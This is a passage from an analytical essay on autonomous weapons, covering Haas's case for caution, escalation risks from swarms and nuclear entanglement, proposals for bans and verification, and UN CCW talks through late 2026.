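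Weapons that can already fire by themselves have made mistakes even without such tricks. In the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot air defences fired on friendly forces. Horowitz blames false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe, and Leys notes that its operators had learned to trust the software when there was no time to think. This is more direct evidence about autonomy than the drone shootdowns. It also suggests that a human supervisor who simply accepts what the machine reports is a weak safeguard.

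The most serious error would be to destroy nuclear weapons by accident. Haas warned of "patterns of damage or threat" to an opponent's strategic forces. The phrase, which he quoted without naming its source, appears to come from the American political scientist Barry Posen, whose 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* examined how a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union might endanger Soviet nuclear forces. On this view, the attacker's intentions matter less than what the defender sees. A defender that is losing radars, command posts and missiles one after another may conclude that the enemy is trying to disarm it, and may use its nuclear weapons while it still can.

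Haas's example was China's DF-21, a medium-range ballistic missile. One version carries a nuclear warhead, another carries a conventional warhead for targets on land, and a third attacks ships. All three belong to the same organisation. An American commander would badly want to destroy the anti-ship version, which threatens aircraft carriers, but an autonomous aircraft sent to destroy it might hit a nuclear missile instead. Haas thought only reliable, up-to-date knowledge of which units held which missiles could prevent this, and that even this knowledge might not be enough.

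A pilot in the air might not be able to tell the versions apart either, so the underlying problem is poor intelligence rather than autonomy. Autonomy makes that problem worse if better information reaches headquarters after the aircraft has stopped communicating.

Accurate targeting would not remove the danger either. Laird imagines a war in the Baltic region in about 2030, in which NATO sends autonomous swarms against Russian air defences and command centres in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Although the swarms hit only their intended targets, Moscow could take the attack as the start of a campaign to disarm it, because Russia's nuclear forces rely on the same kinds of defences and command networks. Crewed bombers could cause the same alarm, but Laird argues that autonomous weapons would add to a conventional threat that Russia already fears.

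### When two swarms meet

In Haas's examples, people either choose to escalate or have sent out the weapon hours earlier. He leaves out a case that Altmann and Sauer describe, in which escalation begins between the machines.

If two swarms of autonomous weapons patrol close to each other in a severe crisis, each may have only a fraction of a second to respond to an attack before it is destroyed. A sensor in one swarm could mistake a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket, and the software would fire back at an attack that never happened. The second swarm would then respond to real fire, and the two states might be fighting before any officer had read the first alert.

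No armed force can properly rehearse such an encounter, because it cannot train against its enemy's actual software. Leys adds that making the software fully predictable would not solve this, because an adaptable opponent could exploit the predictability.

Altmann and Sauer compare the danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when high-speed trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices. Automatic circuit breakers suspended the trading, but no authority can halt two hostile states in the same way. During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, but people had at least a few minutes to check them and held back each time.

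The flash crash is good evidence that interacting programs can produce a result nobody wanted, but weaker evidence that the result would be a war. Two small swarms might destroy each other, but their governments would have lost only machines, and Lin-Greenberg's teams took such losses calmly. One government might blame a malfunction, which Leys thinks could let both sides back down without losing face. The danger is much greater if crewed ships or aircraft are within range, or if the software may go on to attack other targets. Altmann and Sauer accept that the mechanism does not apply when only one side has such weapons.

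Altmann and Sauer also see a danger of deliberate attack. Swarms may be cheap and hard to defend against, and they don't put the attacker's soldiers at risk, so a government may see an advantage in striking first. Swarms could also attack the antennas, sensors and command systems that nuclear forces depend on. They argue that even if nobody expected such a strike to succeed, the possibility would make nuclear powers more nervous.

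Horowitz thinks the effect will depend mainly on how confident each nuclear power is in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that lacks this confidence may fear that a fast conventional war will destroy its leadership or its weapons before it can react. It may then prepare to launch on warning, or give local commanders advance permission to fire. A more secure state has less reason to take such risks.

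He also doubts that AI will soon make nuclear forces easy to destroy. To destroy a country's mobile missile launchers, an attacker would have to track them all at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Small underwater drones lack the power and communications to follow submarines reliably. Horowitz finds sensible arguments on both sides and too little evidence to choose between them. His main subject is the use of AI in nuclear forces, so he answers only part of Haas's question. But his reasoning suggests that an accidental strike on a few nuclear missiles would be most dangerous against a country that doubts the rest would survive. He names North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, as states that may feel this vulnerable, while Haas was thinking mainly of the United States and China.

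## Did Haas want the weapons banned?

Haas neither called for a ban nor ruled one out, but his advice would have delayed the weapons he wrote about. He ended his essay in The National Interest with what he called a realist case for caution. In international relations, realists explain states' actions mainly by power and security, and give less weight to law and morality.

Haas mainly recommended that the burden of proof lie with the proponents of autonomous weapons, especially where nuclear weapons are at stake. If officials were unsure whether an autonomous aircraft might destroy nuclear missiles by mistake, they would keep it out of service until its supporters had shown that it would not. Haas also wanted governments to explore mutual restraint "as a serious option". At the very least, he thought, they should study the strategic risks much more thoroughly before turning prototypes into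 operational weapons. This was a milder request than the one Heyns had made in 2013, when he asked states to halt even testing, because Haas would have let engineers keep flying prototypes.

Haas did not explain what would count as proof, who would judge it, or whether mutual restraint meant a treaty or something looser. But he urged the states leading the competition to pay for research into the effects of an "AWS revolution", and added that they might use what they learned to avert it. Averting it altogether would require something close to a ban. Haas therefore left open the outcome campaigners wanted, though he dismissed their "righteous indignation" and described them as "in search of the next class of weapons to ban".

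### What will decide the matter?

Haas wrote that the decision would "ultimately turn not on legal or moral issues" but on the practical question of whether the advantages of removing human supervision at the point of attack justify the risks. He worded this as a forecast, but he also used it to set aside the campaigners' case. A forecast doesn't justify that, because governments may ignore a sound argument.

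The campaigners' case against autonomous weapons would hold even if the weapons made every crisis calmer. Klare (2019) explains in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* that the law requires an attacker to tell fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. In recent wars, fighters have mounted weapons on ordinary pickup trucks and hidden them under tarpaulins. Klare thinks a hardened veteran might tell these trucks from civilian ones but doubts that a robot would. He also asks whom a court could hold responsible if a machine killed unlawfully.

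Haas's practical question also has a moral side, because whether an advantage justifies a risk depends partly on who gets the advantage and who bears the risk. An accidental nuclear war between the United States and China would kill people in countries that had no say in whether to take that risk.

The best defence of Haas is that he was describing what influences the governments that build such weapons. By 2019 two dozen states wanted a treaty banning them, according to Klare, but a few with advanced robotics programmes, notably Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, had blocked it. An official unmoved by the moral argument may still listen to a warning about national security. Haas's claim has therefore been fairly accurate as a forecast about the leading military powers, but less accurate for the many states that had no such weapons to give up.

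Campaigners soon made the strategic case too. In July 2015 AI researchers published an open letter calling for a ban. One of its drafters followed it with an article in Defense One, *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots*, which argued that arms races make disputes between rivals more frequent and more likely to escalate. Haas was more careful, noting that research on whether arms races lead to war has moved towards "more complex and less gratifying narratives".

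### Old dangers and the burden of proof

Haas also conceded that none of the dangers he described was new or unique to autonomous weapons, and that they would probably persist even if nobody built one. This seems to undercut his main recommendation. Submarines already go out of contact and pilots already hit the wrong targets, so it is not obvious why supporters of autonomous aircraft should have to prove more than supporters of existing weapons do.

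One reply is that a danger can grow without being new, so a government that wants to add these aircraft should have to show that the extra risk is tolerable. Navies have decades of experience with submarines that cannot always communicate, but nobody has comparable experience with autonomous aircraft spending half a day over a nuclear power's territory. Waiting too long is also the less serious mistake, because a government can still buy the aircraft later but cannot undo a nuclear war.

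Waiting is riskier in ordinary military competition because, by Haas's own account, a rival that fields the weapons first may gain a substantial edge. He also acknowledged that advocates might say the weapons strengthen deterrence and reduce vulnerabilities, but he did not respond to that argument. A government would find it hard to impose the burden of proof on its own developers while its rival imposed none, so Haas's advice on proof would probably work only if governments also followed his advice on mutual restraint.

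Engineers can test some things, such as whether an aircraft reliably stops attacking after a set number of hours, but nobody can rehearse an encounter with an enemy's swarm. Requiring proponents to prove such an encounter safe before deploying swarms near a rival's would therefore amount to a ban on that use. On this point Haas was closer to the campaigners than his tone suggests.

American policy puts some of the burden of proof on developers. The Pentagon's 2012 directive required designs that leave people "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials had to approve most new autonomous weapons. The 2023 directive that replaced it kept both requirements. This policy is closer to Haas's advice than to a ban. But the government that wants the weapon also judges the proof, and officials may approve a weapon that meets the rules even if it alarms a rival.

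### From the same risks to a ban

Altmann and Sauer started from much the same risks as Haas and concluded that states should adopt a preventive ban, a treaty prohibiting the weapons before they are widely deployed. The treaty would prohibit a practice, not the technology, because AI and robotics have too many civilian uses to ban. Their model was the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which leaves other uses of lasers legal. They thought the moment was favourable because in 2017 the world had not yet divided into states with autonomous weapons and states without them, 19 governments supported a ban, and 116 leaders of AI and robotics companies had urged the UN to do more.

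They considered a moratorium, which would allow time for the kind of study Haas wanted. They rejected it because so much of the technology is civilian that any state could easily break the agreement.

Haas also rejected a voluntary code of conduct, under which states would promise to follow existing law and review their new weapons more rigorously. Only a few states carry out such reviews, and none has to share the results. More importantly, a code would address the legal worries but do nothing for stability.

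The remaining alternative was a deal among the leading powers to limit encounters between swarms or forbid autonomous attacks on targets such as nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer doubted that any capable state would accept the loss of military power, and noted that the deal would not address humanitarian concerns.

Such a deal is the closest of the three to Haas's mutual restraint, but it would have a significant drawback. In his example of China's DF-21 missile, an aircraft that cannot distinguish the nuclear version from the anti-ship version would have to spare both.

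However, these objections also count against a ban. A state could break a ban as easily as a moratorium, and a power that refuses to give up some uses of a weapon is unlikely to give up all of them. Altmann and Sauer admit that a ban would be as hard to verify as a moratorium. They argue that its expected benefits might persuade governments to pay for verification, but they offer no evidence that the leading powers agree. Their stronger argument is that only a ban would address all the legal, moral and strategic objections to autonomous weapons.

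### How could anyone check?

Inspectors could not verify autonomy by counting weapons, as they can with missiles, because an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely controlled one. The difference may be a checkbox on a screen. No state would let foreigners inspect the software that runs its weapons, and if one did, it could change the software back minutes after they left.

Altmann and Sauer therefore proposed investigating attacks afterwards. Every relevant weapon would carry a "glass box" that logs the data passing between the weapon and its operators. The state would keep the full record of each attack, while the box would store the time and a hash, a short code computed from the record. If anyone later altered the record, its code would no longer match the stored one. If another state suspected that a machine had chosen its own target, an international organisation could ask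 for the record in encrypted form and check whether a person had made the decision.

The box would guard better against forged records than missing ones, since a government could claim that the data was lost with the aircraft. It also could not show how much thought the operator had given to the attack. The drafter writing in Defense One warned that an operator may push a button "yet have no meaningful control". Haas's concerns also suggest that a mistaken strike could start a war before anyone had examined the record. In a slower crisis, though, the record might help a government convince its opponent that nobody had ordered the strike.

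### Killing leaders in wars between states

Haas later wrote more pessimistically about what rules could achieve. In *The evolution of targeted killing practices* (2017), Haas and Fischer argued that autonomous aircraft, combined with the existing military thinking of advanced Western states, could extend the killing of chosen individuals from the campaign against terrorism to conflicts between states. This would further weaken long-standing norms on the use of force, and they thought international regulation was unlikely to prevent it. Political and military leaders' insistence on central control might soften the effect but would not remove it.

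This does not contradict the 2014 essay, because governments might agree to keep autonomous weapons away from nuclear missiles and still use them to kill an enemy general. But Haas changed his emphasis. In 2014 he set legal and moral questions aside, and three years later he and Fischer treated the weakening of legal norms as a danger to the international order.

The killing of Iran's leader in 2026 fits their expectation that targeted killing would spread to conflicts between states. It provides little evidence for or against their claim that autonomy would help targeted killing spread, because a state that knows where a leader is can attack with crewed aircraft or ordinary missiles.

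### Twelve years of talks

The diplomacy that began in Geneva in 2014 has moved slowly. After three informal meetings of experts, CCW members set up a formal expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group later received a mandate to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". A speaker quoted in the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* called this a "carefully crafted formula". It let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text without settling whether it would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

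Under the elements summarised in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and time of operation, and be able to stop them where feasible. Diplomats wrote these measures to protect civilians, but a time limit would also reduce the danger of a strike after a ceasefire. The Red Cross wants further measures, including bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The first ban would not cover Haas's radar-hunting aircraft, but the second might. The second ban had broad support, but the group left it out of its final text.

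The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a few states cannot block it. On 29 October 2026, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against and China abstained, so neither of the two powers whose rivalry most worried Haas supported the resolution. The full Assembly has yet to vote, and such resolutions do not oblige states to negotiate.

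The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates to move towards a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to draft a protocol within a year. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029.

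The CCW works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the cuts to the text on the conference's last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still had the experts "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the conference's final document does not record who objected.

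The experts now have until 2028 to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The new mandate goes a step further than the old one, which asked only for elements of a text, but any member can still veto a binding protocol.

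The American position also reversed the burden of proof that Haas recommended, under which the weapons' supporters would have had to show that the existing limits were enough. In a paper of 4 November, 日本時事新聞 reports, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces used them properly.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. They could then adopt one without Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the states that joined. It might influence what other countries buy, but it would not restrain the United States or China unless they joined.
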